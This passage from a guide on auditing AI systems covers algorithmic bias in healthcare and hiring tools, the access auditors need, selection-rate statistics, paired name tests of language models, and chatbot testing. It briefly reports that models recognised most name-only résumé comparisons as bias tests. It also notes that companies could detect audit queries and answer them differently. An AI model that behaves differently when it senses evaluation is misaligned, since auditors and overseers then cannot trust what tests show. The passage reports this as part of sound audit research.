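
The explanation was that the developer had trained the software to predict patients' medical costs, while the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The software predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs understated how ill Black patients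 were. The researchers point to possible reasons for the lower costs, such as difficulty in reaching care, discrimination by doctors and lower trust in the health system.

The researchers' test for bias compares patients who have the same score, *R*, on some outcome, *Y*:

average *Y* of Black patients with score *R* = average *Y* of white patients with score *R*

The two sides are roughly equal when *Y* is cost, which makes the software appear fair, but not when *Y* is the number of chronic conditions. An auditor cannot determine from the formula which outcome to use.

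To gauge the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but no retrained model produced the 46.5 per cent. When the researchers did train new models, identical except for their targets, the effect was smaller though still large:

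| Target of the new model | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

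The researchers worked with a hospital that used the software. They did not need the software's weights or the manufacturer's help, and had no contact with the company until they had finished the study. Through the hospital, they had the scores, the insurance data that went into the software, patients' race and, most importantly, medical records that showed how ill the patients were. They also knew what the software was predicting, so they could explain the gap as well as measure it.

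Black-box access alone would not have revealed the bias. If an auditor had submitted pairs of invented patients who differed only in race, both patients in each pair would have received the same score, because race was not an input. The researchers found the bias by comparing the outputs with separate evidence of patients' needs. Later work suggests that this check does not require a huge dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased prediction target using 1,024 patient records, about 3 per cent of those available. The records still had to contain other outcomes to compare with cost.

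Hiring tools can have the same problem. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these tools often predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. The pymetrics models learned from a client's current employees, so an auditor would want to know how the client chose those people and whether they were good at the job. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that every important audit should record who chose a system's objective and what alternatives they considered.

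In Cen and Alur's Facebook example, the trouble came from the objective, which gave extra weight to emoji reactions. Outsiders who watched the feed might have noticed many angry posts, but they could not easily have told whether the ranking formula favoured these posts or people were writing more of them. Access to the training procedure could have exposed the weighting directly.

### Questions about how a system was made

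Some questions are about what the developer did, and no set of outputs can settle them. Shen and colleagues describe what a developer would have to disclose to answer several of these questions, and how difficult each answer would be to verify.

To check consent and licensing, an auditor needs the dataset itself, along with a record of what each person agreed to or the licence for each work. The auditor could draw a random sample from the training data and ask the developer to show the permission for each item. Checking every item is rarely practical, so Shen and colleagues expect regulators to rely partly on complaints from the owners of the data.

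For personal data, a developer could let people submit a name or document and learn whether it was in the training data. An auditor would still need the training data itself to check the answers.

Contracts, payment records and interviews can show how a developer treated the workers who labelled its data. If the developer hired them through another firm, the auditor may need that firm's records too. The workers may be the only people who can say that the official account is wrong.

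When a company advertises a high score on a published test, it matters whether the model was trained on the test questions. The best evidence is a search of the training data for those questions, along with records of how the developer tried to remove them. Outputs can give a clue if the model does much better on the published questions than on new ones of similar difficulty.

Output testing cannot show a developer's intent. Two companies could release the same biased hiring model, one without knowing about the bias and the other after reading an internal report that described it. The models' outputs would be identical. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator would need dated test results, design documents, messages about the decision to release the model and testimony from the people involved. Even this evidence may be inconclusive, since people do not always write down their reasons.

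### Is the tested version the one in use?

An output test covers the version the auditor tested, and applicants may face a different one. The developer may have updated the model, the vendor may have rewritten the instructions, or the employer may have changed the cut-off. The auditor may also have used a demonstration account with default settings. A dishonest company could recognise an auditor's queries and answer them differently. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, similar false answers could not be detected from predictions alone.

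The people using a system change as well. At Barcelona Activa, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An audit of either year alone would have given a poor estimate of the gap in the other.

Version records reduce this risk. They should state which model version was running, with which instructions, settings and cut-off, and between which dates. A company can keep much of this without access to the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what a business using another firm's model can hold, including logs, the instructions in force, the documents the system looks up and a record of its actions. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies use contracts that guarantee access to change logs and independent testing. Private employers could ask their vendors for the same terms.

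An auditor can use samples of real use to check whether the test version behaves like the one the company uses. For example, the auditor could pick 200 applications at random from last month's logs, run them through the test version and compare the new scores with the recorded ones. If the system always gives the same score to the same application, any mismatch needs an explanation. A language model's output can vary between runs, so the auditor should first run some applications several times to measure the normal variation. Ideally, the auditor chooses the sample rather than the company. The check also requires the company to have kept its logs.

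Real use can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. Complaints from applicants are therefore worth reading, although they cannot show how common a problem is.

### Access should match the question

Casper and colleagues argue that a company worried about secrecy can let auditors run tests on its model remotely without copying the weights, or have them work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement, much as nuclear inspectors visit facilities. These arrangements cost money, and researchers are still working out how to make remote access both flexible and secure. They make more sense for a large developer than for a small employer, which may not have access to the weights itself.

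The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues recommend greater access when an audit calls for greater scrutiny. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, which means deciding what to presume, such as that a tool does not discriminate, and what evidence would overturn that presumption. The auditor can then ask for the access needed to collect that evidence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) likewise judges evidence in relation to a specific claim.

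For an audit to work, the company must not decide alone what the auditor sees. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage. When they removed or altered parts of people's records to protect privacy, even simple comparisons between groups could become unreliable. An auditor may therefore be granted the right kind of access and still receive data too poor to answer the question.

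The table gives the least access that could produce useful evidence on each question. A hard case may need more.

| Audit question | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the tool select men and women at different rates? | Black-box access with realistic applications, or records of real decisions that include applicants' sex |
| Does changing only the name on an application change the score? | Black-box access |
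| Does the score reflect real need or ability equally well for each group? | Scores for real people, their group and separate evidence of their need or ability |
| Why does a gap between groups exist? | Outside-the-box access to the target, training data, settings and instructions; sometimes white-box access |
| Does the model have rare or hidden failures? | Black-box access can find some; white-box access allows a stronger search, but neither can rule them all out |
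| Did the company give the auditor genuine answers? | Raw scores as well as decisions, preferably with white-box access, or logs of real use for comparison |
| Is the tested version the one in use? | Version records and a random sample of logged cases |
| Did the developer have consent or a licence for its data? | Consent records or licences, and at least a sample of the training data |
| Did the model train on a particular person's data? | A search of the training data, with a way to verify the result |
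| How did the developer treat its data workers? | Contracts, payment records and interviews with workers |
| Were the test questions in the training data? | A search of the training data and records of how the developer filtered it |
| Did the developer know about or intend the harm? | Internal documents, dated test results and testimony |

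## How is a system that ranks or selects people tested?

Suppose an employer uses a tool that either forwards each application for a customer service job to a recruiter or rejects it. The employer hires an auditor to check whether the tool treats men and women equally. The auditor of a real tool would have to make the same choices as the auditor in this example.

### From scope to impact ratio

The auditor first chooses which decision to test. Here it is the tool's decision to forward an application, not the recruiter's decision to interview someone, so the test does not show whether recruiters narrow or widen a gap that the tool creates. The federal hiring guidelines published by the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, start instead with the whole selection process for a job. If that process shows no adverse impact, federal agencies usually do not expect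 the employer to examine each part of it.

The auditor next chooses which groups to compare and what data to use. This audit compares men with women, although New York City's law would also require comparisons by race, and by race and sex combined. Records of real use show what happened to the people who applied, under the employer's own settings. Constructed applications let the auditor test rare cases, but they may not resemble the real ones. New York's rules allow test data only when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. They also let auditors pool records from several employers to get a larger sample. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, points out that employers set different cut-offs, so a pooled figure may reveal little about any one of them.

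The auditor in this example uses six months of the employer's own records, which cover 100 men, 100 women and 20 people who did not state their sex. Leaving those 20 aside for now, the auditor finds that the tool forwarded 50 of the men and 40 of the women.

The men's selection rate is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50 and the women's is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. This just satisfies the four-fifths rule from the EEOC guidelines. If the tool had forwarded one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78.

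To test a tool that scores or ranks people, an auditor also has to decide which scores count as success. New York's rules use the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, which can hide a gap at the top of the ranking. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the women's rate divided by the men's is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men and 5 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

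The four-fifths rule is losing official support in the United States. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines that contain the rule were unlawful because they encourage decisions based on race. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has also sent a plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Auditors can still use 0.8 as a benchmark. New York's law does not depend on that figure, since it requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

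### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

Even a tool that ignored sex completely would rarely forward exactly the same share of men and women. A two-proportion test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone tends to produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. In this audit p is 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45, so:

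z = 0.10 ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × 0.02) ≈ 0.10 ÷ 0.070 ≈ 1.4

By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant, because a tool that selects men and women at equal rates in the long run would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time. It would produce a gap with a z of 1.4 about 16 per cent of the time, so the auditor cannot rule out chance. If the audit found the same two selection rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, z would be about 4.5, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 audits.

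| Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio | z | Below 0.8? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.4 | No | No |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 4.5 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 | No | Yes |

The ratio measures how large the gap is among these applicants, and z measures how hard that gap is to explain by chance. A small employer's ratio can look alarming because of two or three people, while a large employer can have a real gap of only two percentage points. Under the EEOC guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

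A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of long-run ratios that fit the data reasonably well. With 100 people in each group, the interval runs from 0.59 to 1.09. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from 0.73 to 0.88. The larger sample makes it almost certain that the tool forwards men more often, but the long-run ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

### Who has to prove what

A statistical test starts from a presumption called the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur treat a whole audit as such a test and compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, where whoever wants to overturn the presumption bears the burden of proof.

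The choice of presumption can decide the result. Suppose the standard is a long-run impact ratio of at least 0.8. An auditor who presumes that the tool complies would pass it, because the figures of 50 and 40 do not overturn that presumption. An auditor who presumes that it does not comply would fail it, because the same figures are compatible with a ratio as low as 0.59. To pass the second kind of audit, the employer would need much better evidence. If the tool forwarded 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, for example, the interval would run from 0.86 to 1.03, entirely above the threshold.

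Cen and Alur point out that the presumption also affects how much data a company will hand over. An employer has little reason to supply records that might show its tool is noncompliant unless it has to prove compliance. New York's law does not specify which presumption applies. Requiring employers to prove compliance would be hard on small ones, because a firm with 50 applicants a year could not do so from its own records, even if its tool were fair.

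Cen and Alur find another problem with the phrase "statistically significant" in the New York rules. A result is statistically significant when it rejects the auditor's starting presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, more records will not produce a statistically significant confirmation. A rule requiring auditors to collect data until the result was significant would therefore make little sense for fair tools.

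An auditor can wrongly fail a tool that complies (a false positive) or wrongly pass one that does not (a false negative). The usual 5 per cent significance threshold limits the rate of false positives but not the rate of false negatives, which depends on the size of the sample and of the real gap. If a tool's long-run selection rates are 50 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women, an auditor with 100 people in each group has only about a 29 per cent chance of getting a significant result. To have an 80 per cent chance, the auditor would need roughly 390 people in each group.

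### When applicants do not state their sex

The 20 people of unknown sex still have to be dealt with. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such people could move a ratio by supposing that they all belong to one group. Let *a* be the number of women known to have applied, *s* the number of those women whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants of unknown sex. If all *x* are women, the women's selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected every one of them and highest when it selected every one:

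*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) ≤ women's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

With *a* = 100, *s* = 40 and *x* = 20, the lowest rate is 40 ÷ 120 = 0.33 and the highest is 60 ÷ 120 = 0.50. Dividing both by the men's rate of 0.50 gives an impact ratio between 0.67 and 1.0. So the tool might fall well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, or it might select both groups at the same rate.

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group, and offer the bounds as an illustration. The assumption barely matters in this example, since the possible range is 0.66 to 1.00 if the 20 missing people could be any mixture of men and women.

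The auditor may also know what the tool decided about the 20 applicants of unknown sex, and Gerchick and colleagues suggest using those decisions to tighten the bounds. If the tool forwarded 9 of the 20 and all 20 are women, the women's rate is exactly 49 ÷ 120 and the ratio is 0.82. If the auditor does not know how many are women, the range is again about 0.67 to 1.00, because the 9 forwarded might all be men and the other 11 all women, or the reverse. The only real remedy is to learn more applicants' sex, and New York's rules do not let auditors infer it from names or other details. With 100 unknown applicants instead of 20, all assumed to be women, the ratio could lie anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4 if the tool's decisions about them are also unknown.

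Among applicants of known sex, the women's impact ratio was 0.80, which is not below the threshold, and the gap was not statistically significant. However, the sample was too small to rule out a substantial disadvantage for women, and the 20 applicants of unknown sex could move the ratio below 0.7. The audit therefore neither established adverse impact nor ruled it out, and the report should explain this uncertainty as well as giving the ratio. The auditor could sensibly recommend repeating the calculation with records from a longer period, which the EEOC guidelines also suggest when numbers are too small to be reliable.

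### Small and overlapping groups

Comparing men with women, and then Black applicants with white applicants, can miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once. These invented figures show an extreme case:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Black | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

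The impact ratio is 1.0 by both sex and race. But Black women and white men each have a selection rate of 0.40, against 0.60 for Black men and white women, so their ratio is 0.67. Milder versions of this pattern occur in practice. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés. The model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men, so an audit by race alone would have averaged the scores of Black men and Black women together.

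Dividing applicants into more groups leaves fewer people in each. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are Native American, a single decision moves their selection rate by 10 percentage points. New York's rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids publishing a nearly meaningless number, but the smallest groups may never appear in an audit. The EEOC guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure used in the same way elsewhere. The auditor can also write test applications, with enough for every group.

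### Changing only the name

In a paired test, which applies the matched-applicant method to software, the auditor sends the tool two copies of an application that differ only in a name or another signal of identity. Only pairs in which the tool accepts one copy and rejects the other can reveal a preference.

If the name makes no difference, such disagreements should fall either way equally often, like tosses of a coin. McNemar's test checks whether they do. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the first group's copy succeeds, and *c* the number in which only the second group's copy succeeds:

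χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If an auditor sends 200 pairs to the customer service tool, and it accepts only the man in 12 pairs and only the woman in 4, then χ² = (8 − 1)² ÷ 16 = 3.06. This is not significant, even though the disagreements favour men three to one.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on a much larger scale. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each of 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. In 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate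 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times:

χ² = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

This is overwhelming evidence of a preference for white names, although the gap in acceptance rates was only 2.1 percentage points (510 ÷ 24,024). The two candidates received different answers in only 5.8 per cent of pairs.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. Most of those tested for gender preference favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Even if no model had any preference, 14 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive about half the time. The same problem arises when an auditor compares many groups or repeats an audit every quarter. To guard against it, Gao and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests (0.05 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.0036),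 and two of the nine results were no longer significant. They also adjusted for the four pairs that shared each advertisement, which were not fully independent.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models less biased first overcorrected and then settled near neutral. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. They favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no clear preference in 2026. But the study has only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained, so it does not establish why their behaviour changed.

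A paired test detects only the effect of the signal that the auditor changes. A tool that penalises career breaks could pass every pair that differs only in gender and still have a poor impact ratio, because more women take such breaks. Conversely, a tool may have a good impact ratio because women apply with stronger qualifications, even though it scores each woman lower than an otherwise identical man. Using both tests is therefore worth the extra work.

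### What recent résumé experiments found

The newest models show little response to names alone. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates side by side. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models rated minority applicants higher individually but ranked some of them lower. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons to see whether this pattern held in their three areas, and none was significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting gap was 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

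They took more care than most to show that their test could detect a gap. They planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. For hiring, they also ran what amounts to Cen and Alur's reversed presumption. Before collecting extra data, they chose a margin of 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking gap the charity study had found. They then showed that any hiring penalty was below 0.052. In lending and triage, they could not rule out a penalty as large as the margin.

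Vohra and Ravikiran also found several ways in which the design of an audit can produce a misleading result:

- When four copies of one résumé differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time. But they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of fairness towards racial groups in particular. Asked in their own words what such a request was for, the models called it a test of bias or fairness 89 per cent of the time. When the researchers hid the comparison among résumés of varying quality, this fell to 2 per cent.
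- Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 places in the ranking. This was about twice the largest effect of race or sex on the same measure, though the difference between the two effects was not itself significant. An auditor should vary the order of candidates so that no group benefits from being listed first.
- After the researchers reworded the instructions, a gap of 0.32 seemed to open up against Black applicants. In fact the Black and white names in that part of the study were attached to different applications. Once the researchers compared like with like, the gap shrank to 0.01.

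Keita and colleagues got a different result when they varied more than the name and asked for more than a decision. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Names, titles, pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases varied, while work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. The average salary estimate was 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. In the ordinary recruiter role, GPT-4o-mini's average estimate was $899 higher for men.

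Part of that gap came from the descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To remove this effect, the researchers tested four of the models on 300 résumés with the same descriptions for both sexes. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the senior role. The results on race are harder to interpret because the models, when asked to identify the group, identified the white versions as white only 8 per cent of the time and mostly answered that they could not tell.

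The experiments measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. A model may shortlist men and women equally and still suggest lower pay for the women. Bias may also enter earlier, when a model summarizes résumés. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) varied the names on 1,073 artificial résumés and collected nearly a million summaries written by language models. It found that the names mainly affected the evaluative language in the summaries. A recruiter who reads only the summary would not know that the name had affected the wording.

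Experiments on older models also reached conflicting conclusions. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found that software for matching résumés to jobs favoured names associated with women in 11 per cent of cases, while Haozhe An and colleagues found that language models favoured white over Hispanic applicants in emails about hiring decisions. For current models, the evidence suggests that a name alone has little effect on a simple shortlisting decision. The evidence is much less reassuring about salary estimates, or about the longer and more realistic instructions under which Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. An employer should therefore test each kind of output it uses, with the instructions it gives the system.

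### Fairness measures that conflict

Even with perfect data, an auditor may find that a tool is fair by one measure and unfair by another. Cen and Alur give the example of a rule that limits the difference between two groups' selection rates. If a very selective employer accepts 5 per cent of men and 2.5 per cent of women, the difference is only 2.5 percentage points, but the impact ratio (the women's rate divided by the men's) is 0.5.

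A deeper conflict arises when one group has a larger share of qualified applicants. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants can do the job, perhaps because the employer's advertisements reached fewer qualified women. The tool forwards 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones, whatever their sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people forwarded | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
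| Unqualified people forwarded | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% |
| Share of qualified people forwarded | 80% | 80% |
| Share of forwarded people who are qualified | 86% | 73% |

A qualified woman has the same chance as a qualified man. Yet the women's impact ratio is 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule, and a recruiter will find that the women the tool forwards are less often qualified. No adjustment can make all three measures equal, because they are linked:

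selection rate × share of forwarded people who are qualified = share of applicants who are qualified × share of qualified people forwarded

Both sides of the equation give the share of all applicants who are qualified and whom the tool forwards. For men, 0.56 × 0.86 and 0.60 × 0.80 both come to 0.48. The selection rate and the other two measures can all be the same for men and women only if the same share of each group is qualified, or if the tool forwards no qualified people at all. Here, 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women are qualified. Unless the employer could make the tool more accurate or attract a different pool of applicants, equalising the selection rates would mean turning away more qualified men or forwarding more unqualified women.

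Cen and Alur also describe individual fairness, which requires that a system treat similar people similarly. The difference between two people's scores must not exceed some fixed multiple of the difference between the people. A paired test checks the simplest case, where two people have no relevant differences and should get the same score. For any other pair, the auditor has to decide how similar the two people are, for example whether five years working in a shop is close to three years in a call centre.

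Because the measures can lead to different conclusions, an auditor should choose one before seeing the results, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their main test. Otherwise a company could try several measures and publish the most flattering one. Gerchick and colleagues mention a similar risk, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the best-looking results. The choice also depends on the available data. An auditor can calculate selection rates from a tool's logs and applicants' stated sex. The other two measures in the table require knowing who was qualified, and employers seldom find out how well the people they rejected would have done the job.

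## How is a chatbot or AI agent tested?

An auditor can count how often a tool forwards or rejects applicants, but a chatbot can answer one question in thousands of acceptable ways and at least as many unacceptable ones. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or changing records. Its text may hardly matter, because the harm lies in what it does. Chatbots and agents can also respond differently to the same request, because language models normally choose their words partly at random.

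A furniture retailer, for example, might hire an auditor to find out how often its AI assistant makes mistakes. The assistant answers questions about deliveries and returns and can issue refunds of up to $200.

### Testing the whole system

The assistant consists of a language model, the vendor's instructions to it, a search tool that looks up the retailer's policies, a filter that blocks some replies and a connection to the payment system. If it gives a customer the wrong deadline for returning a sofa, any of these could be at fault. The model may have invented the deadline, or it may have accurately repeated last year's policy because nobody deleted the old document.

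A chatbot can mislead its users by accurately reporting false information from a document it retrieves. On 20 October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating survey data. By then, poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had picked up its numbers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the numbers had also reached chatbots' answers about 15 US midterm races. The report comes from Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that was monitoring those answers. A test of the model without its search tool would have missed the problem.

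The auditor should therefore test the assembled system as customers use it, with the retailer's own settings. Aviation has worked this way for decades. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes aviation's principle that finding faults in a whole system requires testing the whole system. It cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as an example of failed integration. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors.

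When a test of the whole system finds a failure, the auditor can examine the parts to explain it. For example, if a chatbot gives a wrong deadline and the auditor has saved the documents that the search tool returned with each answer, the auditor can quickly check whether the error came from the model or from an old file.

### From harms to test questions

The auditor starts with the harms that matter for how the company uses the system. For example, a retailer's assistant could easily refund the wrong person, but it is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. For each harm, the auditor needs inputs that might cause it and must define what counts as a failure before anyone sees the results.

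| Harm | Test input | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information about returns | Questions customers asked last month | Any statement that conflicts with the current policy |
| Refund to an impostor | A request from someone who has the order number but not the account email | A refund without an identity check |
| Leak of personal details | "Where is my neighbour's parcel?" | Any detail of the neighbour's order |
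| Worse service in Spanish | The same questions in English and Spanish | More errors or refusals in Spanish |

The last row is a test of group differences, and the statistics for hiring tools apply to it with little change.

Logs of real use are the best source of ordinary questions, because people who invent questions tend to write tidier ones than customers do. A company with logs can also see how common each kind of request is. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51 per cent of US conversations in the company's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting, and that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 per cent. An uninvited auditor has no such logs and must guess what people ask.

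Ordinary questions alone will contain few attempts at fraud, so the auditor also writes difficult and hostile inputs. The results of the two sets need separate treatment. Suppose 90 per cent of real conversations are routine questions, of which the assistant gets 1 per cent wrong, and 10 per cent are complaints, of which it gets 12 per cent wrong. The failure rate in use is:

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 12% = 2.1%

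If the auditor tested equal numbers of each and took a simple average, the answer would be 6.5 per cent, three times too high.

Test questions can be faulty too, even when they are simple. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 315 "families", each containing a question and close variants of it, and dropped 64 because too few people could solve the original question. They then rejected 115 of the remaining 251, nearly half, for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. An auditor who doesn't check the questions may report errors in the test as errors by the chatbot.

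### How many trials are enough

Suppose the auditor draws 300 different questions at random from the logs, asks each once, and finds no failures. If the assistant's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest rate that the result cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

A system that answers all 300 test questions correctly could still have a failure rate of about 1 per cent. For a retailer with 10,000 conversations a month, that could mean 100 customers with wrong answers. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, so the auditor would need roughly 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000. If the auditor finds 6 failures in 300 trials, the estimated failure rate is 2 per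 cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4 per cent.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. An auditor who asks 60 questions five times each also collects 300 answers, but an assistant that answers a question correctly once will probably do so again, so the repeats add less information than new questions would. In the extreme case, where all five answers to a question are always right or always wrong, the auditor has only 60 independent trials, and a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of about 5 per cent.

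Repeats are still worth having because they measure something else, which is whether the assistant can be relied on. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time will be right five times running in only

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

or 77 per cent of cases, if its errors are independent. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that must get five steps right to finish a task. With 20 steps, its chance of success falls to 36 per cent.

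A chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time may have a 5 per cent chance of error on every answer, independent of its other answers, or it may always get the same 5 per cent of questions wrong. The two chatbots look identical if the auditor asks each question once. If the auditor asks each question five times, the first will be right every time on about 77 per cent of questions and the second on 95 per cent. They need different repairs, because the second has a fixed list of bad answers that someone could find and correct.

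### What Humanity's First Exam found

Kelly and colleagues measured this kind of consistency in 18 models. Their final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and they ran each question six times on each model. The usual score is the share of runs that are correct. Their stricter measure is the chance that four runs, picked at random from the six, are all correct. If *c* of the six are correct, that chance is:

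*c*/6 × (*c* − 1)/5 × (*c* − 2)/4 × (*c* − 3)/3

A single wrong answer has a large effect. If a model answers a question correctly in five runs out of six, its usual score is 83 per cent, but its chance of four correct answers in a row is only 33 per cent. The researchers then multiplied these chances across the four questions in a family, which gives the chance that the model gets all 16 answers right.

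The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. All five could get at least one right answer in every family, so in that sense they were capable but inconsistent.

But the strict scores are much better than independent errors would produce. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.97^16). The errors must cluster in certain questions or families. This should encourage auditors, since clustered failures are easier to find than scattered ones.

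These figures do not show how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model had got it wrong during development. Also, 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from visual tasks, which a text-only assistant never faces. Individual volunteers made mistakes too, solving 90.8 per cent of the original questions.

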